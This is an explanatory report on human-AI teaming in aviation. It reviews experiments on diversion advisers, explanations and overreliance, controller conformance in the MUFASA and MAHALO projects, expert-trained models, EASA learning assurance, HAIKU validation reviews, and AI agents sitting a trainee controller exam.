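That conclusion depends on the quality of the advice. The researchers designed every scenario so that the recommended airport was the best the algorithm could find. In the risky cases, it offered only a 40 to 65% chance of landing at the first attempt, but every alternative was worse, so pilots lost nothing when they stopped checking. If the system had used an outdated weather report, the same behaviour would have been overreliance. The experiment shows that explanations can replace checking, but it did not test whether that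 is safe.

### Supporting the pilot's own reasoning

A more recent experiment did include a poor recommendation. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that advises pilots on diversions. They started from the idea that a recommendation makes people reason backwards, looking at an answer and checking it for faults. Airlines teach pilots to reason forwards, often with a procedure called FOR-DEC, which starts with establishing the facts, listing the options, and weighing the risks and benefits before deciding. A pilot who works backwards can easily miss an option or a fact that the system left out.

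The team therefore designed "continuous support", which helps with the early steps. During normal flight, it highlights possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, so that the pilot can keep a backup plan in mind. In an emergency, it adjusts the highlights but never recommends an airport. The 32 professional pilots used four versions in a desktop flight simulator, with eight pilots assigned to each.

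All the pilots handled the same three situations in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and in the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. The system's recommendations were reasonable in both. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport while the pilot was on the way there. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in its table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic.

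| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Plain table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports, with problems highlighted | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both combined | Problems highlighted | Recommended airports, with problems highlighted | 3 of 8 |

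Recommendations significantly increased the risk of the error compared with the baseline (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The estimated risk was six times as high, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval was 0.92 to 39. The evidence that continuous support protects pilots is weaker. The difference between three of eight with continuous support and six of eight with recommendations could easily be chance (p about 0.31, two-sided exact test).

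With continuous support alone, the system gave no advice, so the four errors were not strictly overreliance on advice. Its highlights did influence pilots, however. The system marked Berlin in red because the runway was slightly wet, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all, and seven of the eight went to Berlin.

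Every version that made recommendations also highlighted how the airports met its criteria, so the study did not compare explained and unexplained advice. It still shows a limit of such explanations. The highlights correctly reported what the system had considered, so they could not show that it had overlooked the traffic. In the group with recommendations alone, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

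Three pilots wondered why the system had made a particular recommendation, which is what most explanations address, but 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. Pilots need to know this to notice what is missing. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the baseline offered.

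Recommendations saved time in some situations. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table, a difference just short of statistical significance. Continuous support saved 99 seconds and the combination 119. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, again just short of significance. This was probably because many of the pilots had already picked Casablanca as a place to land quickly and only needed confirmation. None of the pilots had prepared for the closure of Hamburg, and they took about equally long to decide with each version.

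The experiment was more realistic than most, but each pilot flew without the colleague who would normally cross-check the decision. The poor recommendation also always came last, after two good ones. This order resembles real service, where pilots usually come to trust a system before it fails, but a different order might have produced fewer errors.

### Experiments outside aviation

Researchers in other fields have tested explanations much more often, usually with lay people and simple artificial tasks. Zhang and colleagues reviewed this work up to 2024 and found mixed results, though explanations tended to encourage blind trust. They cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) on whether people and AI together do better than either alone, and by Eiband and colleagues (2019) on "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no information. Expertise does not necessarily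 prevent overreliance, which Bussone and colleagues (2015) found in a study of explanations for clinical decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed, however, that explanations can reduce overreliance under certain conditions, although according to the review, real applications may not often meet them. One plausible condition is that the explanation lets users find an error faster than they could without help. The enlarged runway image in Daedalean's landing aid does this, but the ARTIMATION heat map probably did not, because controllers had to work out which coloured area belonged to which aircraft.

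Showing how confident the model is seems more promising than explaining its reasons. According to the review, experiments have repeatedly found that confidence figures help people decide when to rely on a model. Showing these figures also fits EASA's objectives on monitoring a system's limits. However, the figures must be accurate, and a model can assign high confidence to wrong advice. An unusual storm, for example, could make both the advice and the confidence figure unreliable.

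Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, by asking for their own decision first or imposing a delay. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures can reduce overreliance. However, people dislike them and get no help while they work out their own answer. A controller with ninety seconds left could not use a system that first made them wait, but a crew choosing a diversion airport could, and some of the pilots in the diversion experiment suggested this approach themselves. One captain compared it to keeping his own opinion back until the first officer has spoken, so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

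It is uncertain how well these findings carry over to aviation. People doing an online task have little reason to care about the result and often have no other source of information. A controller has a radar screen and years of practice, which should make errors in the advice easier to catch, but also has other traffic to handle and less time to check.

### Why the benefits are hard to find

The explanations disappointed largely because their content was irrelevant. The heat map left out the scoring criteria, the delay charts showed factors that controllers could not use, and the diversion adviser could not warn about traffic missing from its data. A better explanation might have helped in the first two cases, but in the third the pilots needed information from outside the system.

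But content is probably not the only reason. The MAHALO project added text on the "when", "what", "how" and "why" of its advice and also found no main effect of transparency. Unfamiliarity may have contributed in ARTIMATION. The bare solution resembled tools the controllers already knew, while the other displays were new to them, and a few practice scenarios could not make up for that.

The controllers blamed time pressure, but in the experiment they had at least 30 seconds with each display and no other traffic to manage. Their complaint was a believable prediction about real work, but the experiment did not measure any delay. Time pressure also cannot explain why experts who had half a minute to study a heat map did not feel they understood the reason for the advice any better.

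The samples were too small to detect anything but large effects. If half of all controllers accepted a certain wrong proposal and an explanation reduced that to a quarter, a researcher would need about 58 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. ARTIMATION had 21 in total, and partly made up for this by showing every display to every person. This design is harder to use with planted errors, because someone who has caught one will look more carefully for the next.

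Small samples also make positive results less trustworthy. The ARTIMATION papers compare several questionnaire scores and brain measures across displays and groups. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce one significant result on average even if nothing had an effect. Results close to that limit, such as the p = 0.048 for willingness to use the heat map, therefore warrant caution.

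Overreliance is hard to measure when advice is accurate, because participants rarely see an error. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a controller who handles 20 conflicts in a session has only an 18% chance of encountering any errors. Researchers therefore have to plant errors that a careful operator could find, as in the Hanover case. Planting many of them would make the system seem unreliable and put participants on guard, which would hide the overreliance the experiment was designed to measure.

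The most serious weakness is the choice of measures. For example, if 90 of 100 pieces of advice are right, one explanation might only persuade controllers to accept advice more often, whether it is right or wrong, while another might help them distinguish good advice from bad.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 72 | 81 | 81 |
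| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 90 | 84 |
| Right advice accepted or wrong advice rejected | 74 | 82 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation would score higher than the useful one in a study that measured agreement, as the NASA experiment did. Even the number of correct responses, in the last row, rises from 74 to 82 with the persuasive explanation, because most of the advice is right and controllers accept more of it. Only the second row shows that they have become slightly worse at catching errors. That row should count for much more than the others in air traffic control, because a controller who rejects good advice can usually find another safe solution, while accepting bad advice may bring two aircraft too close together.

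## AI that learns from operators' own decisions

In the ARTIMATION experiment, the algorithm's priorities differed from the controllers'. Developers can reduce such mismatches by training the AI on what operators do, which might also mean that its advice needs less explanation. In human-supervised learning, a model learns from operators' recorded decisions, labels, preferences or corrections, and experts check what it has learned. Conformance is how closely the resulting advice matches what the operator would have done.

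### From a recorded decision to a frozen model

Developers usually begin by recording experts in a simulator. The *Project Deliverables* web page of MAHALO, the EU project that has tested conformance most fully, describes a simulator that saves the radar picture and every human or automated action in machine-readable files. A simulator can show the same conflict to many controllers, or to one controller several times. Recordings of real traffic are cheaper and more varied, but they may not include, for example, a phone call from the next sector that explains an odd instruction.

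The developers then label each decision, turning it into an answer the model can learn. A turn of 7 degrees might become "northbound aircraft, 6 to 10 degrees left". Experts should also mark slips, as well as instructions unrelated to the conflict, or the model will learn those too.

After training, the developers test the model on traffic it has not seen. This traffic has to be substantially different from the training traffic, because researchers often create new exercises by rotating old ones, and a model trained on one version may do well on another just because it has memorised the first. For a model meant to serve a whole group, it makes sense to hold back all the recordings of some controllers from training as well. The test should also cover the full range of conditions in which the system will work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*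 (2026) offers a method for defining that range. Applied to an airborne collision avoidance system, the method gave a more detailed definition than earlier attempts for the same use.

Suppose the model's solution differs from the controller's in 150 of 1,000 test conflicts. Experts review both solutions without knowing which is the model's and decide whether one is wrong or both are acceptable. They should also check some of the 850 matching cases, because a model that has learned a common mistake will produce the same solutions as the controllers who make it. The developers correct the labels or collect more examples, retrain the model and test it on new traffic. Finally, they freeze the model by fixing its parameters and storing that version with its data and test results.

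For what EASA calls "learning assurance", the applicant has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. In its 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask how applicants selected and labelled their data, and whether the data are representative.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to copy experts is to make their recorded actions as probable as possible under the model. Training minimises this loss:

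L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Here sᵢ is a traffic situation, aᵢ is the expert's action in it, and N is the number of examples. π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that action.

Suppose ten controllers each solve the conflict between the eastbound and northbound aircraft. Six turn the northbound aircraft left to pass behind the eastbound one, three turn the eastbound aircraft right to pass behind the northbound one, and one controller turns both slightly. If the model gives the three solutions equal probabilities, the loss is 1.10 (using natural logarithms). The loss is lowest, at 0.90, when the probabilities match the proportions of controllers who chose each solution (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1).

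A system that always recommends the most probable solution would agree with 60% of these controllers. If the same proportions hold for all controllers, two picked at random would agree only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), which is less often than the system would agree with one of them. A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless developers compare it with how often the experts agree with each other.

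Some models predict a heading instead of choosing between categories, and they can average controllers' safe turns into an unsafe one. With the third aircraft behind the eastbound one, the northbound aircraft is safe if it turns 4 to 10 degrees left or more than 15 degrees right. If half the controllers turn it 7 degrees left and half turn it 17 degrees right, a model that minimises the average squared error will learn the mean, 5 degrees right, which takes the aircraft too close to the eastbound one. Categories avoid this problem if they are narrow enough. A label of "1 to 10 degrees left" would be too wide, because it combines a safe turn of 7 degrees with an unsafe one of 2.

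### Learning from preferences

Experts can also compare two finished plans and choose the better one. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each plan a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the experts' choices as probable as possible. For example, if eight of ten experts would rather slow the northbound aircraft than climb it, slowing it scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than climbing it. If seven of ten would rather climb it than turn both aircraft, climbing it scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than turning both. Slowing it therefore scores 2.23 higher than turning both, so the model predicts that about 90% of experts would prefer slowing it, even though nobody has compared those two options.

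That prediction assumes all the experts share one scale of preferences, so it could be wrong if some care most about fuel and others about the number of radio calls. The scores are also only relative. An expert shown two unsafe plans will still pick one, so the system needs an independent check on aircraft separation that no preference can override.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

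Before anyone could build a reliable copy of a controller, researchers tested whether controllers would want one. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment in which the "automated" advice was a replay of controllers' own past solutions. The study, part of the MUFASA project, had 16 participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Most worked en-route traffic, and three were trainees about to qualify.

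The controllers first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute exercises. The exercises used four basic traffic situations, each in four versions that the researchers had rotated and given new waypoint names. About two weeks later, the controllers returned to try what they believed was an automated aid. Half its advice replayed the controller's own solution to the same conflict, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to respond. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

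| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Both differences were significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.007), and the controllers also rated their own solutions higher. Traffic complexity had an equally large effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic, possibly because time pressure kept them from fully evaluating the advice.

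Most surprisingly, controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. Westin ran further studies to find out why. One tested whether controllers were biased against machines, by telling five of them that the advice came either from a colleague or from automation. They preferred the human adviser in a questionnaire, but their behaviour in the simulator did not show this preference. In another study, with nine trainees, a more informative display improved understanding, but the trainees accepted their own solutions only slightly more often than other people's.

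A fourth study compared solutions controllers had produced by hand. Controllers disagreed with each other. They repeated their own broad decisions, such as whether to send one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. One recorded solution is therefore an imperfect guide to what the same controller will want next time, which probably explains some of the rejections.

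Westin uses two aircraft crossing at right angles to show why experts differ. Under international right-of-way rules, an aircraft with another on its right gives way, so the eastbound aircraft would have to give way. Controllers often ignore this rule and turn one aircraft behind the other, because that solution needs little monitoring. Some prefer to turn both aircraft slightly so that they share the detour.

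The replays guaranteed a close match, but all the advice in the experiment was workable, so a controller could have accepted everything without harm. The experiment shows that familiar advice is easier to accept. It didn't test whether controllers would catch a mistake in advice that looked familiar.

### The MAHALO experiment

The MAHALO project set out to build an AI that learns from controllers' own decisions and to test it together with explanations. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which reports the project's first results, sorts advice into four kinds. Advice that matches the controller and is transparent comes from a "perfect AI", while advice with neither quality comes from a "stupid AI". Advice that is transparent but doesn't match the controller is "peculiar", and advice that matches but isn't transparent is "confusing". The scheme describes matching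 advice as "the right thing", which assumes that the controller was right.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two with faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy, who averaged 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 16.5. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six versions of six situations. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent that did the routine work and advised them on conflicts.

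The advice came from three kinds of model:

| Model | How the team made it | What it was meant to match |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Researchers looked for patterns in one controller's repeated solutions | That controller |
| Group | A neural network learned from many controllers' solutions | The group's usual choice |
| Optimised | A learning algorithm tuned a conflict-solving formula to keep aircraft apart with small detours | No one |

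The group model received the solution-space diagram as an image and chose between 16 ranges of heading change. The team had planned to train personal models in the same way, but there was too little data and they performed inadequately. The team therefore built the personal models from patterns in each controller's solutions, with only six examples of a given conflict. Van Rooijen and colleagues had earlier trained personal models for 12 novices, in an experiment that Westin and colleagues review. These models predicted the novices' solutions better than models trained on everyone's data, especially for novices who were consistent.

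MAHALO trained its group models on more data, with 720 recorded solutions for the Italian model and 1,296 for the Swedish model. But the Swedish model used data from both countries, so more than half of its examples came from Italy.

The team combined each model with three displays. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The second added the solution-space diagram, and the third added text explaining the solution and the intended closest distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, with tracks meeting at 68 and 134 degrees. They could accept the advice, change it slightly or substantially, or, in Sweden, reject it and work with the other aircraft.

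The team measured acceptance, agreement, workload, response time and how far controllers changed the planned separation. Controllers also rated whether the advice resembled their own solution and whether they understood it. The type of model affected several of these measures, but its effect on agreement differed between conflicts:

| Country and angle | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
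| Italy, 68° | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group | Optimised |

In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimised advice and 1.62 with personal advice. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, the averages were 2.02 nautical miles with optimised advice and 0.70 with personal advice. Controllers responded significantly faster to personal than to group advice, but only in the Swedish 68-degree conflict.

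Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with. The Swedish results largely support this, but the Italian ones do not. In the 68-degree conflict with the simplest display, Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the advice from their personal model (p = 0.005). The personal model had failed to match the way they solved conflicts, so the low ratings for its advice are weak evidence of whether controllers want advice that resembles their own solutions.

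The optimised model also differed between the countries. In Italy it gave advice 20 seconds into the exercise and aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, while in Sweden it gave advice after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for more than 10 miles. The Swedish controllers may have disliked the advice because it came late and involved a large detour, regardless of whose decisions it was meant to match.

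Transparency had no main effect, meaning richer displays did not raise or lower the results overall. But for acceptance, similarity and understanding, the team used a test that compares all nine combinations at once and cannot isolate the effect of the display. The finding is therefore strongest for agreement, workload, response time and changes to the separation.

The displays may have had opposite effects on different controllers. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more information, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues suggest that this information let controllers compare the planned separation with the one they preferred. They split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised model's target. With the most detailed display in that conflict, the typical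 controller in the closer half left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles.

If this is right, the explanation worked, because controllers learned the system's goal from it and those who disagreed with that goal acted accordingly. But the team made 84 comparisons between small groups, and about four would be significant by chance alone. It found 11 significant differences, ten of which favoured the closer half. The pattern is plausible, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

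### Should advice resemble the operator's?

Familiar advice is quicker to check, and a new system may need to offer it to gain acceptance. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) combine the lessons of MAHALO and ARTIMATION. They see the greatest benefit in advice that closely matches the controller's own decisions and comes with little explanation, and they argue that an effective system does not necessarily need to be transparent. MAHALO's mixed results only weakly support this. A controller also has to judge whether the system is effective in the conflict on the screen, and its average performance is not enough to tell.

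A model that copies operators will copy their mistakes. If controllers at one centre habitually underestimate a tailwind, a model trained on their recordings will do the same, and its advice will look right to them. Developers can remove solutions that led to a loss of separation, but not unsafe ones that happened to turn out well.

Copying controllers' decisions can also hide better solutions. Controllers tend to disregard speed changes in en-route airspace, so a model trained on their decisions would seldom suggest one, even though slowing the northbound aircraft by 34 knots is enough to solve the crossing. Westin found that trainees used speed changes more often when a display showed them what those changes could do, so some habits come from the tools people have had.

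An AI that copies a controller's decisions is also less able to catch that controller's mistakes. Suppose the controller and the AI each overlook a relevant aircraft in 2% of conflicts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the aircraft in 4 of 10,000 conflicts. If the AI has learned from the controller and makes half its mistakes in the same conflicts as the controller, both will miss it in 100 of 10,000.

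Westin is also concerned that personalised advice can raise trust regardless of how reliable the system is, which makes personalisation an ethical matter as well as a technical one. Another of Westin's concerns is that it may disrupt teamwork, because controllers hand traffic over to each other and train to work in similar ways. Personalisation may suit the flight deck even less, since individual differences between pilots are less welcome there.

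Supporters can reply that a system need not copy everything controllers do. Cocchioni and colleagues advise against merely replicating human decisions. They want developers to measure personalised systems against performance targets, and they want the system to explain its reasons when its solution differs from the controller's preference. They suggest personalising the target separation, so one controller might get solutions with 7 miles of separation and another with 9. Software could still check every solution against the 5-mile minimum, using a method that doesn't rely on the controllers' recordings.

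This seems the best compromise where several solutions are safe and the choice between them is a matter of style, but it is less convincing where one solution is clearly better. Westin also suggests that conformance may matter mainly while a system is new. But if the system's style later changed, operators who had come to trust it because it was familiar would have to learn to trust it again.

The guidelines also recommend giving advice before the operator has decided what to do. This saves effort but removes the protection against overreliance that comes from deciding first.

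### Choosing and paying the experts

The number of examples a model can learn from is limited by how much time controllers have to provide them. MAHALO's controllers solved 36 conflicts in a session of about three hours, or 12 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 examples would take more than 800 hours of controllers' time, and their employer would have to cover their shifts. Comparing two plans may be much quicker than solving a conflict, so developers could record a moderate number of solutions and use the remaining hours to have controllers compare plans where the model's predictions are uncertain.

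The experts should include people from different centres and with different levels of experience, not only instructors and enthusiasts. Paying by the hour is safer than paying per label, which rewards haste. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend collecting data over a long period and involving operators in building the model, so that it captures what they consider important. The employer should also agree in advance not to use the recordings to assess individuals, because controllers who fear being assessed may solve conflicts by following standard procedures instead of working as they normally do.

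When experts disagree, developers need to know whether the disagreement is about facts or preferences. A calculation can largely settle whether a plan keeps two aircraft 5 miles apart. But whether to turn one aircraft or both is often a matter of preference, and a majority vote would discard a good solution. MAHALO's controllers tended to fall into two clusters, one preferring larger separations than the other, and a model trained to recommend the average separation might suit neither group. Developers could keep both styles and let controllers choose.

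### What a rejection can teach

Once operators use a system, their responses provide more data for it to learn from. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues want AI to learn from operators' corrections, as part of a "co-evolution" in which both sides adapt. But a rejection alone is hard to interpret, because the advice may have been unsafe, late or merely unfamiliar. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers rejected 64 of their own solutions when these were presented as advice, so a system that treated every rejection as an error would have learned to avoid solutions the controllers had used themselves.

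What the controller did instead is more informative. If they turned the northbound aircraft 12 degrees left when the system had advised 7, they probably wanted more room. Developers can record this as a preference for the second plan over the first and train on it with the Bradley–Terry model. A short list of reasons would help further, as long as controllers can fill it in after the busy period:

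| Reason for rejecting the advice | What developers might do |
|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft | Check the calculation and add the case to the safety tests |
| The pilot had reported turbulence | Give the system that information |
| The advice came too late | Change the timing |
| I prefer a different safe solution | Record a preference, not an error |

Only the last reason is mainly about preference. Retraining on the turbulence case without adding pilots' reports would teach the model to avoid a good turn in smooth air.

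Accepted advice can also mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 controllers would turn the northbound aircraft without advice, and half of the other 40 do so because the system advises it. The new data will show 80 controllers choosing that turn, and a model trained on them will overestimate how many would choose it on their own. If the advice was wrong, the model will also learn from the decisions of controllers who relied on it too much. Developers should therefore record whether advice was on the screen, and keep collecting some decisions made without it.

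### Learning before service and during it

A system could use this feedback immediately, changing its parameters during a shift, or developers could save it for a later version. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers only the second approach. Tests before approval apply to a particular set of parameters, so if the parameters change afterwards, controllers are using a system that nobody has tested. A system that learns during a month of storms might start leaving unnecessarily wide gaps between aircraft, and two centres that started with the same system could end up with different ones.

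A system that keeps learning is also harder to explain. Pham and colleagues favour continued learning, but acknowledge that people struggle to keep up with a system whose decision-making keeps changing. For example, a controller may learn that the system usually delays the slower aircraft, but this may no longer be true a week later.

Freezing a model also has a drawback, because traffic and procedures change while the model stays the same. In its 2026 paper, EASA asks how organisations will detect such drift after a system enters service. They can collect data during operations, train a new version separately, repeat the tests, release it with a new version number and retrain staff where needed. A setting that lets controllers choose their preferred separation requires no learning in service, and developers can test its whole range beforehand.

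Reinforcement learning can also take place entirely in a simulator, before approval. The 2024 paper does not cover it. This matters for preference learning, because developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model towards scores derived from experts' comparisons. EASA's June 2026 draft includes reinforcement learning, but according to Unmanned Airspace, the agency's proposed rules of November 2025 cover only supervised and unsupervised learning for now.

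Even a frozen model trained on experts' decisions could not yet be used for every task. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept supervised learning in air traffic systems at all but the two most demanding of its software assurance levels, which reflect how serious a failure could be. It will accept unsupervised learning, which has no expert labels to check against, only at the least demanding level.

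## Testing the operator and the AI together

In user validation, representative operators use the system in realistic conditions, and researchers check whether operator and AI together do the job safely. Developers need it because tests on recorded traffic can show how often a frozen model is right, but not what controllers do when it is wrong. HAIKU's diversion team also considered the operator and the AI together in its design. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) treat the crew and the assistant as one system, so a requirement can apply to both together. For example, a requirement might be that the crew notices within a minute that a proposed airport has closed, which depends on the display as well as the pilots.

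### Questions for each stage of development

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* links validation to technology readiness levels (TRLs), a NASA scale from 1 (a first idea) to 9 (a system ready for operation). At levels 1 and 2, designers decide who is in charge and whether one person or a team will use the system. At levels 3 and 4, operators walk through scenarios with early prototypes. Levels 5 and 6 end with a full demonstration in a realistic simulator, and work at levels 7 to 9 prepares the system and the organisation for service.

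Kirwan's 165 requirements are questions in eight areas. The stages in the table are approximate, and a team can return to a question when the design is more mature.

| Area | Questions | Typical subject | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Operators' part in design and hazard studies | Throughout |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether the operator can refuse a task | TRL 1–2 |
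| Sense-making | 44 | Situation awareness, explanations, emergencies | TRL 1–4 |
| Communication | 21 | Misunderstandings in spoken dialogue | TRL 3–4 |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether the whole crew gets the same picture | TRL 3–4 |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Ways to check the AI's output independently | TRL 5–6 |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs | TRL 7 onwards |
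| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance and well-being | TRL 7–9 |

The figures Kirwan lists for these areas actually add up to 167. EASA's guidance also contains 51 of the requirements. Many of the others deal with matters such as staffing, which a regulator may leave to employers but which can determine whether anyone uses the system.

Thirteen of the sense-making questions concern explainability. One is whether the system explains in operational terms how it derived its advice, and another is whether the operator can see the data it did not use as well as the data it did. The second would have been useful in the Hanover diversion, where the system left out other traffic, but only if the system had received traffic data. A question from the area of errors covers that case better. It is whether operators have enough "unfiltered" displays, which do not depend on the AI, to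 verify the situation themselves.

Kirwan considers levels 3 to 6 the most important because designers decide then how people and the AI will interact. If they leave human factors until later, training may be the only thing they can still change, and Kirwan calls it a poor strategy to train people to operate a poorly designed system.

### How a review works

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes a review team led by a human-factors specialist. The other members are the design's owner, at least one AI developer and at least one operator who has tried the system. The team answers each question with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and gives a reason. Each analysis takes one to five days.

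The answers depend on the team's judgement. In the tower review, one question was whether the display makes it clear when a situation that triggered an alert has been resolved. The team answered "yes" because arrows on the electronic strip mark the new landing order, but added that the arrows might need to be more apparent, since some participants had missed them in the first simulation. "Not yet" would have been a better answer, because a controller who misses the arrows may follow the old order. Measuring how many controllers noticed the change, and how quickly, would have been better still.

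The team also went through the assistant's operation step by step and asked what could go wrong. If the connection between the software and the display fails, the old sequence numbers stay on the screen and look valid. The strips in the version that Venditti and colleagues describe therefore include the connection status. Unannounced flying-school traffic has no automatic strip, so the assistant must accept strips that controllers create by hand. Because a change of sequence may coincide with a change of controller, the team proposed adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist.

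The diversion team, dos Reis and colleagues, used a more formal method called STPA, which looks for hazards in how each part of a system controls the others. Alongside it, they ran exploratory simulations to compare ways of dividing the work between crew and assistant before building a high-fidelity version. They hoped the analysis would also provide evidence for certification, but had not yet evaluated this.

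### What HAIKU found

The startle prototype, FOCUS, is designed to calm the pilot as well as direct their attention. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) describe cockpit lighting that pulses to suggest a ten-second breathing cycle, a wristband that imitates a heartbeat of 60 beats a minute, and cues that point to neglected instruments. Five pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator and gave positive feedback.

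Kirwan's review of the same prototype raised 27 issues for the design team to consider or test. They included whether the pilot could tell if the assistant was on, whether its cues would interfere with other alerts, and how the pilot would keep an overview of the flight while being directed to single instruments. The pilots had found the red colouring too strong and suggested spoken cues. The team added these cues and tested changes with 12 pilots in a second round. In both rounds, the pilots had little time for the explanations on a separate screen, which fits EASA's view that real-time explanation has no benefit in an emergency.

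Another 12 pilots tried the diversion assistant. Controllers who tried the tower assistant thought it would help most when they were busy. Some planned to use it only part of the time to avoid losing their sequencing skills.

Kirwan reports that participants in all three simulations noticed when something was wrong, which was usually due to an error in the assistant's database. But the paper does not give the number of errors or the proportion participants caught. Without an independent list of the errors, a researcher knows only about the errors that someone noticed.

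The review also found that operators did not over-trust the assistants, because they knew these were prototypes. This is weak evidence of how operators will behave in service, since that reason for caution will no longer apply once a regulator has approved the system. Nobody had taught the participants to recognise when the AI was malfunctioning.

All six HAIKU prototypes had been through a first round of validation by February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. In early 2025, researchers were still analysing the second startle trial, and Venditti and colleagues were planning a final tower trial with a high-fidelity prototype. The project ended on 31 August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. CORDIS's page of the same title lists a second validation report and describes what it covers, but gives no results.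 The published papers by HAIKU's researchers therefore contain more evidence on how reviews improved the designs than on whether the final versions made operators safer.

### AI agents in a trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird began with the narrower question of whether an AI agent can control traffic well enough to pass the exercises set for human trainees. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the five-month basic course at the NATS training college, which follows the requirements of the UK Civil Aviation Authority. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which parts of the course should apply to software. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out radio communication and "human factors", which includes a student's attitude to training.

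The agents could practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector, but the team kept the three exam exercises hidden, as the college does with its students. In each 30-minute exercise, an instructor graded every competency on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A separate certified assessor then considered all three reports and gave each competency a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor has no fixed pass mark and may overlook a small isolated slip, but not a pattern of errors. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

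The team tested the rule-based agent Hawk twice and the optimising agent Falcon once:

| Agent and date | Competencies graded satisfactory | Competencies graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, even though the assessors recorded no loss of separation in their comments. Controllers have to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that stay safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the controller can't give another instruction. The assessors noted that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times.

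In the crossing example, slowing the northbound aircraft to 446 knots leaves the required 5 nautical miles only if everything goes to plan, whereas putting the aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically would remain safe whatever their speeds. On a day with accurate forecasts, a test that counted only losses of separation would score the two instructions equally, but an instructor should still mark down an agent that chose the speed change.

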